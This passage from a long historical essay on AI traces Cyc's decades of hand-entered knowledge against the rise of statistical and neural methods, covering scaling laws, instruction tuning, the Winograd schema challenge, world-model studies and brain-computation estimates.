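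Cyc's developers estimated that one worker could enter a paragraph a day. Most articles were one paragraph long, so the encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years, most of it between 1988 and 1993. They also said in advance what would count as failure. If Cyc could not represent at least one article of each type after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". If they were nowhere near finishing the encyclopedia after about ten years, the project would need serious replanning.

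### Forty years of entries

By 1995 the team had used two-thirds of those person-years. According to the abstract of Lenat's article that year, also titled *CYC*, they had put in a person-century of work and entered about a million axioms by hand, from which Cyc had inferred millions more. In 1997 Cyc still did not learn by reading, and Lenat's staff had entered all its rules of thumb themselves. Lenat told Garfinkel that year that he hoped it would start learning from text by 2001. He said the project was "right at the knee of the curve", the point where slow growth turns fast, and he expected Cyc to become a creative member of research groups and make surprising discoveries. He also called it self-aware, because it could answer that it was a computer and identify the machine it was running on and the person talking to it.

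The knee did not come in 2001. By then the project had used an estimated 500 person-years and 50 million dollars. In March 2006 Lenat gave a talk at Stanford titled "Whatever Happened to AI?". *The Voice of the Turtle*, the 2008 article based on it, listed ten factors that had held back the whole field. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described Cyc as a commercial product. For each new customer, the company's staff interviewed experts, read the customer's documents and put what they learned into Cyc. Lenat had wanted the machine to take over this work by 1993, and then by 2001.

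More recently, Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) put the number of rules in the tens of millions. Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long critical history that Liu describes as an obituary, gives totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars.

| Year | Size of Cyc | Labour and money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 10,000 frames, as a target for the first stage | 150 person-years, planned for the encyclopedia | Lenat and colleagues |
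| 1995 | About 100,000 concepts and 1 million hand-written axioms | About 100 person-years | *CYC* |
| 1997 | More than 2 million assertions | Not given | Garfinkel |
| 2016 | 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts, in the version licensed to researchers | Not given | Davis |
| 2021 | Tens of millions of rules | Not given | Cycorp |
| 2025 | 30 million rules | 2,000 person-years, 200 million dollars | Liu |

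These figures allow a rough check on the central idea of 1985, that the more a system knows, the easier it is to add more. The staff produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995, and about 15,000 rules per person-year from then until 2025. If existing knowledge had made new knowledge much easier to enter, output per person should have risen many times over, but it rose by half in thirty years. The comparison is crude, because the sources count axioms, assertions and rules differently, and the later person-years include work for customers. Later entries may also have been harder to write. Even so, there is no sign that output per person accelerated sharply as the system grew.

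Cycorp's staff later described the original plan as three stages of ten years each: entering the foundation, understanding language, and making discoveries. Each stage was to take between 200 and 1,000 person-years, so by that account a total of 2,000 is within the planned effort. The project still fell behind schedule, since all three stages should have ended by about 2014.

### What outsiders could find out

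Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in 1994 and afterwards called for more objective measures of its progress. Seven years later, people were still arguing about his report in a mailing-list exchange, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*. One participant thought that Cyc was well ahead of its rivals and that Pratt should devise better measures himself if he cared so much. Another read the report as a polite request that Lenat stop making claims he could not back up, and thought it clear that in 1994, with half a million rules, Cyc was not yet useful for applying common sense. These opinions about one visit are weak evidence of what Cyc could do, but they show that after ten years of work there was still no accepted way to judge it.

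There was still no such test in 2016, when Davis explained why Cyc is so hard to evaluate. An examiner can score a translation program on its translations, but Cyc has no particular task to score. An examiner could check whether Cyc's assertions are true, but nearly all of them presumably are, because people wrote them. It is harder to measure how much of common sense they cover, because nobody has a list of common sense to compare them with. Outsiders also found the system difficult to use and even harder to inspect, so any serious test would need Cycorp's help. The last extensive description of it was a book from 1990.

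Davis reported that artificial intelligence researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". He quoted Pedro Domingos, a machine learning specialist, who had called it the most notorious failure in the field's history. Domingos had little use for hand-written knowledge of any kind, but Davis had heard much the same from people who worked on such knowledge themselves. A bad reputation proves little, and Davis thought the field might be neglecting something valuable. It is more informative that very few researchers used Cyc when they needed facts about the world. They used Wikipedia instead, or free collections such as WordNet, a dictionary-like database. Davis compared this to mathematicians who own an algebra program but look for their answers in Wikipedia articles.

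He proposed that Cycorp publish a full account of what Cyc could do, and that four or five outside experts spend several months each examining it. Nine years later Liu found no evidence that Cyc was generally intelligent and said Cycorp's secrecy had made matters worse. That secrecy also weakens Liu's negative verdict, because outsiders can't show what a system is unable to do without examining it. But Lenat had good reason to publish a striking success, and a machine that had begun to educate itself would have been hard to keep secret for decades.

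### Lenat's defence

Cyc's supporters could point to its customers. Davis conceded that the customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had been paying for it for thirty years. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, an obituary of Lenat, lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among them. MIT Technology Review describes a case in which Cyc flagged possible insider dealing. It found from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and applied the rule that people who sit side by side know each other.

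That is common sense, and a conventional database would have missed it. But a programmer hired to look for insider dealing could have written the same rule in an afternoon, so the case does not show that Cyc's millions of other rules helped. Liu goes further and argues that all of Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods that larger software companies also sold.

As a second defence, Cycorp argued in its 2021 paper that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, needs large amounts of data and can't explain its results. Cyc needs no training data and can show each step of its reasoning, which matters to a hospital or a bank. This is a good argument for trusting Cyc's answers on subjects it covers, but HAL's conversation ranges over everything, and there are many subjects that Cyc doesn't cover.

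Near the end of his life, Lenat argued for building a common-sense engine like Cyc into large language models, Stanford Magazine reports. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also wrote a paper about what younger researchers could learn from Cyc, and a shortened version appeared in 2023, a month before Lenat died, according to the mailing-list notice *Douglas B. Lenat*. His proposal is reasonable, but it departs from the 1985 plan, in which hand-written knowledge would come first and make it possible for machines to read. By 2023 other people had machines that could process any text without Cyc's foundation, and Lenat was offering his knowledge base as a way to make them more reliable.

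Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. He writes in the mailing-list notice that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but showed part of the way. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in the project, such as ways of representing context, now touch most people's lives. Both tributes are compatible with the view that Cyc was productive research but a poor route to HAL.

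### Would a larger staff have been enough?

If Liu's total of 2,000 person-years is right, a steady staff of about 120 could have done that work between 1984 and 2001. At the project's average of 100,000 dollars per person-year, it would have cost 200 million dollars, which many governments and some companies could have afforded. The result in 2001 would have been roughly the Cyc of 2025, which is not close to a HAL-level machine.

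A hundred times that effort would have required 12,000 people and 20 billion dollars. Nobody has tried this, and its results can't be calculated because nobody knows how much knowledge is required. The 1985 targets were 10,000 frames and then an encyclopedia. Forty years later, 30 million rules had not been enough, and it was no clearer how much more knowledge was needed.

Adding people would also have created problems. Lenat and colleagues worried that a large team would use the same terms in different senses, and they wrote that a continued failure to make good use of such a team could be fatal. They hoped that automatic checks would catch the errors. Davis thought that keeping the inference engine from following the wrong rules was probably harder than collecting the rules. If ten assertions could apply at each step, a six-step argument has a million possible paths, and if twenty could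 apply, it has 64 million. Contexts reduce these numbers, but somebody has to organise them, and Cyc's hierarchy of contexts was fifty levels deep in places.

Cyc's 1985 design left out perceptual knowledge, such as what a scene looks like. A finished Cyc might have known that Dr Hunter was hibernating, but it could not have recognised him in Bowman's sketch or read anyone's lips. HAL would have needed other programs to see and hear, and in 1997 those programs worked only in restricted settings.

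More staff would therefore very probably not have been enough. Lenat expected his staff to enter only enough knowledge for the machine to learn the rest on its own, but in 2016, after more than thirty years, they were still interviewing experts and entering the answers.

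## How did machines that learn from data reach what hand-written knowledge had not?

Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd had begun Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try." Speech recognition engineers already had an alternative, having largely replaced hand-written knowledge of language with estimates from recordings and text. Researchers later made the same change in translation, vision and conversation. They no longer had to list facts one by one, but they also had no list to inspect.

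### Speech, translation and pictures

A statistical speech recogniser searches for the words that maximise this product:

P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce the recorded sound, and engineers estimate it from transcribed speech. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words, which they originally estimated by counting word sequences in text. "Eight" and "ate" sound the same, so only the second factor can distinguish "the ship has eight doors" from "the ship has ate doors". It is higher for the first sentence because "has eight" is far more common in English text than "has ate", so the recogniser can choose correctly without a grammar rule or any knowledge of ships.

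Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed this approach in the 1970s, and around 1990 IBM researchers applied it to translation. Their program used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to estimate which English and French words tend to correspond. It then used the same two-factor product to choose a translation.

In an article about the year 2001, Lenat told IT World Canada that speech understanding succeeded little more often than in 1972, and he blamed the lack of common sense. His point was fair for conversation, but it is hard to reconcile with the dictation software of 1997, which picked phrases out of forty thousand possibilities without any information about what they meant.

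Most sequences of more than a few words have never occurred before, so a program that relies on counting has no counts for them. It also can't use its counts for "mountain" to learn about "hill". Neural networks reduce both problems by representing each word as a list of numbers that training adjusts. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others.

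The most influential early demonstration of such networks came from vision. In the ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses for each picture. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet. It got 15.3 per cent of the pictures wrong, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The runner-up relied on visual features that people had designed, while AlexNet learned its features from raw pixels, with training adjusting every layer. In 1997 Takeo Kanade's programs could recognise a particular helmet but not helmets in general. With AlexNet's method, an engineer can train a network on photographs of many different helmets without specifying what they have in common.

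Somebody did have to label every photograph, though. Text needs no labels, because the next word is already there to check a prediction against.

### What predicting the next word rewards

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens)

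The token that actually came next adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it only 0.01. The training program shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to more text.

Capturing facts about the world lowers the loss, even though the formula does not mention them. Suppose a story reports Frank Poole's death and then has Bowman call each member of the crew by radio. A model will predict the next sentence better if its weights somehow encode the fact that dead people do not answer. Lenat had objected that nobody prints such facts. But writers follow them without stating them, so dead characters rarely answer calls in stories. Capturing grammar, geography and the reasons patients lie to doctors lowers the loss in the same way.

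Training a model to predict the next token rewards learning anything that makes text predictable, including clichés and popular errors. If a crude association between words predicts the next token as well as understanding the situation would, both give the same loss, so training does not favor either.

### Attention and scale

Before 2017, language networks mostly processed a text one token at a time, storing what they had read so far in a fixed-length list of numbers. Early details tended to fade, and the steps had to run in order. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which does not have to pass information along from one token to the next.

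A transformer uses learned weights to compute three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key what kind of information the position has to offer, and the value the information itself. To update a token, a language model of this kind multiplies its query by the key of each token up to that point, entry by entry, and adds up the products. That gives one score per token. The model turns the scores into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of the values. For all tokens at once, the formula is

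attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the step that turns scores into weights. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

When this operation processes the word "flying" in Lenat's sentence about the mountains, it can use "Fred" and "mountains" directly, and could do so even if they were pages away. A large model runs many of these operations in parallel in each of its dozens of layers, and each later layer works on the results of earlier layers. The hardware can also process every position in the training text at the same time, because the whole text is available in advance.

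Developers first train a transformer on a very large and general body of text, a stage they call pretraining. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) how much more of everything helps. They found that the loss falls as a power of the number of weights, N, when data and computing are not the bottleneck:

L(N) ≈ (constant / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of weights therefore reduces the loss by about 5 per cent, and a tenfold increase reduces it by about 16 per cent. Similar laws held for the amount of text and computing.

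Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any additional computing power to train larger models. By their formula, a hundredfold increase in computing called for a model about 29 times as large, trained on about 3.5 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that, for the same increase, model size and the amount of text should each grow tenfold. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier experiments having used one training schedule for runs of different lengths. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used about as much computing as Gopher and did better on nearly every task.

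A laboratory with a scaling law can estimate in advance how far a larger budget will reduce a model's loss, though it cannot use the law to predict which abilities will come with the lower loss. Cyc's backers never had a comparable estimate, and after forty years nobody could say how many more rules it needed.

### Training for conversation and for correct answers

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written. Then they asked people to rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and trained a second network to give each answer a score r, such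 that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the last step they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights so that outputs with a high reward become more probable. The reward was the second network's score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This stage uses very little text compared with pretraining, so it probably adds few facts and mostly makes it easier to draw out those the model already has. It also trains the model to suit its judges' taste, so a wrong answer that they like will score well.

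For some tasks, a program can judge the answer instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek described such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more probable. One version's score on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent without human-written solutions to copy during this stage. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps.

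Such training can take a model beyond imitation, but only on tasks where a program can check the result. A program can confirm that a proof is valid, that code passes its tests or that a chess position is checkmate, but not that HAL has chosen the right words for an anxious astronaut. Stork's 1997 distinction between skills that are easy to specify and those that are not therefore still matters.

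### The mountains over Zürich again

Cyc handled Lenat's two sentences using entries about mountains, planes and passengers. A language model has no such entries, but it can compare the probabilities of different continuations. For example, it can compare "Fred" with "the mountains" as continuations of "Fred saw the mountains flying over Zürich. The flying was done by". "The mountains" is two tokens here, so its probability is the product of two numbers. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

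| Sentence | "Fred" | Fred's rival | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ... saw the mountains flying ... | 0.60 | "the" 0.20 × "mountains" 0.10 = 0.02 | 30 to 1 for Fred |
| ... saw the planes flying ... | 0.06 | "the" 0.80 × "planes" 0.90 = 0.72 | 12 to 1 for the planes |

The numbers would differ in this way because the training text often describes planes flying and passengers looking down at mountains, but almost never describes mountains flying. A model that favored the reading in which the mountains fly would have predicted that text badly, so training would have adjusted its weights to make that reading less likely.

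The sentence about the planes was the hard one for a system of rules, because excluding impossible readings does not settle its meaning. A language model produces probabilities, so it can favour the reading in which the planes are flying without ruling out the one in which Fred is.

The pair is too easy a test, because a model could settle the sentence about the mountains from word associations alone. Yuret's *Language* (1997), a page of research notes, includes a version of Lenat's pair alongside a harder one, in which the police arrest demonstrators because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Either group could fear or advocate violence, so a reader seems to need some idea of why people get arrested to decide who "they" are.

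### The Winograd schema challenge

The harder pair is a variant of one from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2022). His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

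Levesque wanted to exclude shortcuts. The two sentences of a pair differ by only a word or two, and the change must reverse the answer. He disallowed a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. He also disallowed one in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Examiners would pick one sentence from each pair at random, so that guessing would score 50 per cent. People score a little over 90 per cent.

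The pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of the original collection at about three an hour. Formalising the answers by hand was harder still. In *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1*, Bennett studied Winograd's original pair, about the councilmen and the demonstrators, and concluded that this one pair requires a rich scheme of concepts, detailed common-sense knowledge and special methods of inference.

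The only contest took place in 2016. Six programs tried to identify pronouns in sixty passages, mostly from published books, as a qualifying round, and the best scored 58 per cent. Most of the others used hand-written knowledge, which their builders had chosen to fit the published examples, and on new ones they did no better than chance. Within four years the scores on a standard set of 273 sentences had come close to human level. Kocijan and colleagues give these results:

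| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Recurrent language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a transformer without special training | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, a transformer with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, a transformer with extra training on thousands of similar sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a transformer without special training | 88.3% |
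| 2015 | People, on 143 of the sentences | 92.1% |

One experiment from 2019 shows that the older approach had adequate logic but lacked a way to get knowledge into the program. A reasoning program solved 84.2 per cent of a nearly identical set when people analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when software did both jobs.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Gary Marcus, do not accept that the winning systems had common sense. They think they were wrong to assume that a machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. About one sentence in seven could be solved by simple association. A separate analysis in 2021 corrected for lenient scoring, clues left in the sentences and answers that may have leaked into the training text, and the scores fell considerably. Systems that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the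 right explanation for that choice. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted much of this in a 2011 email, warning that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence.

These objections are strongest against systems with extra training on pronouns, and Kocijan and colleagues concede that the 2021 analysis covered only those. GPT-3's result is harder to dismiss, because it came within four points of the human score without any training specific to this task. Its training data may have included the answers, since the sentences had been on the web for years. But the simplest explanation is that its weights contained some of what Levesque wanted to test, in a form that worked for many sentences and failed unpredictably on others.

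### The bitter lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from such episodes. He argued that over seventy years the most effective methods have been general ones that can make use of ever more computing. In his account, researchers work as if their computers will stay the same, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and a few years later a method with less built-in knowledge and more search or learning overtakes theirs. His examples included chess, Go, speech and vision.

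Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that find and capture this complexity. The things he said to leave out included space and objects, which Cyc's staff had spent decades formalising. If he is right, better management would not have saved Lenat's plan, because its main flaw was its premise.

Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had put plenty of knowledge into the supposedly general methods. Image networks such as AlexNet use convolution, which applies the same weights at every position in a picture. Their designers chose convolution because they already knew that an object remains the same object when it moves across the frame. Without it, a network would have to learn this separately for each position, which would take an enormous amount of training. Brooks added that people learn from far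 fewer examples than networks do, and that computing was no longer getting cheaper at the old rate.

His example is sound, but it weakens Sutton's rule less than it seems to. Convolution is a single design decision that applies to every picture, while Cyc needed a separate entry for each fact about pewter and grebes. The history supports Sutton's objection to writing in facts by hand, but it doesn't support rejecting all built-in knowledge.

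*Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, cites two later studies in his favour. The article reports that one reviewed twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference and found strong adherence to his principles. That shows what researchers chose to do, and fashion may have influenced their choices. The other compared methods directly and found that general techniques for stabilising training improved reinforcement learning more than techniques designed specifically for it.

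In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts the historical pattern but asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for it to hold, and what researchers should do about the rest. Sutton's examples cannot settle this, because they are all problems on which scale has already succeeded.

### Do these systems have a model of the world?

Marcus and Yann LeCun doubt that predicting text can produce a world model, which is an internal representation of the current situation and how actions would change it. A system can consult such a model before it acts. HAL uses something of the kind when it foresees what opening the airlock doors will do to the crew.

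Marcus and his co-authors on the Winograd paper used the trophy sentence to explain the worry. The same facts about what fits inside what apply to a trophy in a suitcase and a quart of milk in a bottle, and they are as useful for following a story as for loading a van. A system that uses them only to work out what pronouns refer to does not understand containers. Marcus has argued throughout his career for combining neural networks with symbolic AI, so that a system could use such facts for any task that needs them.

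LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, so he does not object to machine learning itself. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build systems that learn from video and other sensor data. According to Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, he often says that AI still lacks the common sense of a cat. He argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because the teenager already knows how objects behave.

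He also argues that errors accumulate when a system writes one token at a time. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the answer, only 37 per cent of thousand-token answers would avoid such an error. The arithmetic is right, but real errors are not independent or always fatal, and models trained on problems with checkable answers often correct their own mistakes.

In March 2026 LeCun acknowledged that language models were becoming really good at writing code but said that they would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). By June he said that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026).

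Researchers have tested the claim most cleanly in small worlds whose true state they know. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In the best-known experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on the moves of Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it had formed something like a board and was using it to predict moves. *From Tokens to States* (2026) puts the accuracy of such readings above 99 per cent and treats language models as a special case of world models.

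In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues got the opposite result with planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted positions accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Then they gave it a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. If its predictions of position had rested on Newton's laws, those examples should have been enough. The forces it predicted were badly wrong, and the formula that best described them was nonsense and changed with the sample of solar systems. They also tested Othello networks on many small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Evidently, a network can contain a readable board and still not rely on it when it learns something new.

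*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with planets to details of the design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a token that started as random numbers. The tokens for neighbouring positions therefore started out unrelated, and even after long training the network represented space only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not have found a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve, and its internal numbers came to represent Newton's forces.

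So a transformer can learn the laws behind its data, contrary to the strongest form of LeCun's objection. But it did so only after people who already knew the physics chose the right restriction. The original network had not learned the laws from 20 billion tokens of orbits, so the result is closer to Brooks's view than to Sutton's.

The training data matters as much as the design. In an earlier study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but it failed when the researchers forced unusual detours, and the street map implied by its predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. An Othello network trained on random games passed the same kind of test, while one trained on championship games did not. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that random play covers all parts of the game, whereas good players and sensible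 drivers keep to a small part of what is possible. A network learns the structure of its world only as far as it needs to in order to predict its training data. *From Word to World* (2025) reports a compatible result for language models trained to predict what happens next in text-based environments. The models tracked the situation over many steps and helped other programs choose safer actions, provided that the training had covered the relevant behaviour.

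The evidence from full-sized language models is also mixed. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of the company's models, when writing a rhyming couplet, represents candidate rhyme words before it starts the second line. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a different line, which shows that it plans, if only a few words ahead. Another 2025 study found models that could define a rhyme scheme correctly but then failed to apply it, a mistake that a person who could give the definition would not make. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was a probable one, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

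A system can keep part of its world model outside its weights. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a program built around a language model can maintain a map, a file of notes or a simulation and consult it before acting. People could also inspect such a record, which would restore some of the transparency they lost when they gave up hand-written rules.

Lenat's point about unprinted facts may still explain why models learn some things poorly from text, because people describe only what they find worth describing. Adding pictures has not solved the problem. Models that take both images and text have had trouble with relations as simple as "left of" and "under", and a large study from 2026 found that many such weaknesses persist.

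## Were the computers and the data of 2001 enough?

The arithmetic and examples that a learned system needs can both be counted, so it is possible to check a dispute that the researchers of 1997 left open. Stork thought a few hundred supercomputers could do HAL's work, Wolfram thought standard computers already had enough memory and speed, and Kurzweil thought the world would still lack enough of both in 2001. All three were considering the computer that would run HAL. None of them gave a figure for the computing needed to train it, which turned out to be far greater.

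### Estimates based on the brain

The human brain is the only known thing with HAL's range of abilities, so early estimates of the computing power needed started with the brain. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the retina with robot vision programs to estimate how much computing power would match a given amount of nerve tissue. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points of an image, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

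Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ was 200 times higher than Moravec's because he counted every connection between neurons, which comes to 200,000 calculations a second per neuron. Moravec's total comes to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he was estimating the computing power an efficient program would need to do the job of a thousand neurons together without copying each one.

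The step from the retina to the brain is the weakest part of Moravec's argument, and he changed it himself. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10¹², he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. For the 1998 book he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. Computers were getting cheaper fast enough that his predicted date hardly changed. In the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he expected cheap machines to have the required hardware in the 2020s.

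Two decades later, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which compares several ways of making the estimate. He measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions. One method, close to Kurzweil's, was to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. This gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and a program may not reproduce everything the retina does. He also calculated a ceiling by comparing the brain's energy use with the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information.

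Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. His range is wide because neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's detail a program would have to reproduce. He also warned that the experts he interviewed may have leaned toward low figures.

These numbers are best compared with those of ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories and the American nuclear weapons programme. It was the first computer to exceed a trillion floating-point operations a second, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. By November 1997 it had reached 1.34 trillion on Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a very large set of equations.

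| Estimate | Operations a second | Multiple of ASCI Red's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | 10¹² | Less than 1 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | 7 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 75 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 750 |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 7 to 75,000 |
| Kurzweil, 1997 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 15,000 |

Kurzweil calculated a ten-million-fold shortfall in computing speed because he compared the brain with slower, specialised machines. If one of his calculations takes about one ordinary operation, ASCI Red was too slow by a factor of only 15,000.

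Stork's few hundred supercomputers look reasonable by this standard. Three hundred copies of ASCI Red would have performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is four times Moravec's estimate and a little under half of Carlsmith's central one. Wolfram's claim about standard computers is much harder to support. An expensive workstation of the mid-1990s performed about 100 million instructions a second, a millionth of Moravec's estimate. Wolfram could still be right, because an efficient program need not work the way the brain does, though nobody has found such a program. Carlsmith also stresses that none of his methods gives the minimum computation needed.

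Enough speed also does not guarantee a result. In 2020 a single chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. No HAL existed then, although by most of these estimates Fugaku was more than fast enough to run one.

### Training on the fastest computer of 1997

Training a system takes far more computation than using it, because training means running the system repeatedly on different examples. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

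For a language model, a simple rule gives the cost of training. Each token takes about two operations per weight to make the prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the weights, so

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

That comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. A computer that performs 10¹² operations a second, day and night, completes about 3 × 10¹⁹ in a year. The table applies that speed to four systems. The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI systems.

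| System | Operations to train it | Time at 10¹² a second |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 6 days |
| GPT-2, largest version, 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | 60 years |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 10,000 years |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 600,000 years |

Training AlexNet (first row) would have taken less than a week on ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997. Krizhevsky and his colleagues took about as long in 2012, on two graphics cards made for video games. But no vision researcher in 1997 could have used ASCI Red for a week. On a workstation that performed 100 million operations a second, the same training would have taken about 160 years.

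Moravec thought that this difference in access had held back the whole field. The computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades, while the fastest machines improved enormously. Robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances once the researchers' computers started getting faster in the 1990s. He also saw why nobody would lend the field a supercomputer, asking why anyone would tie up a rare 20-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones.

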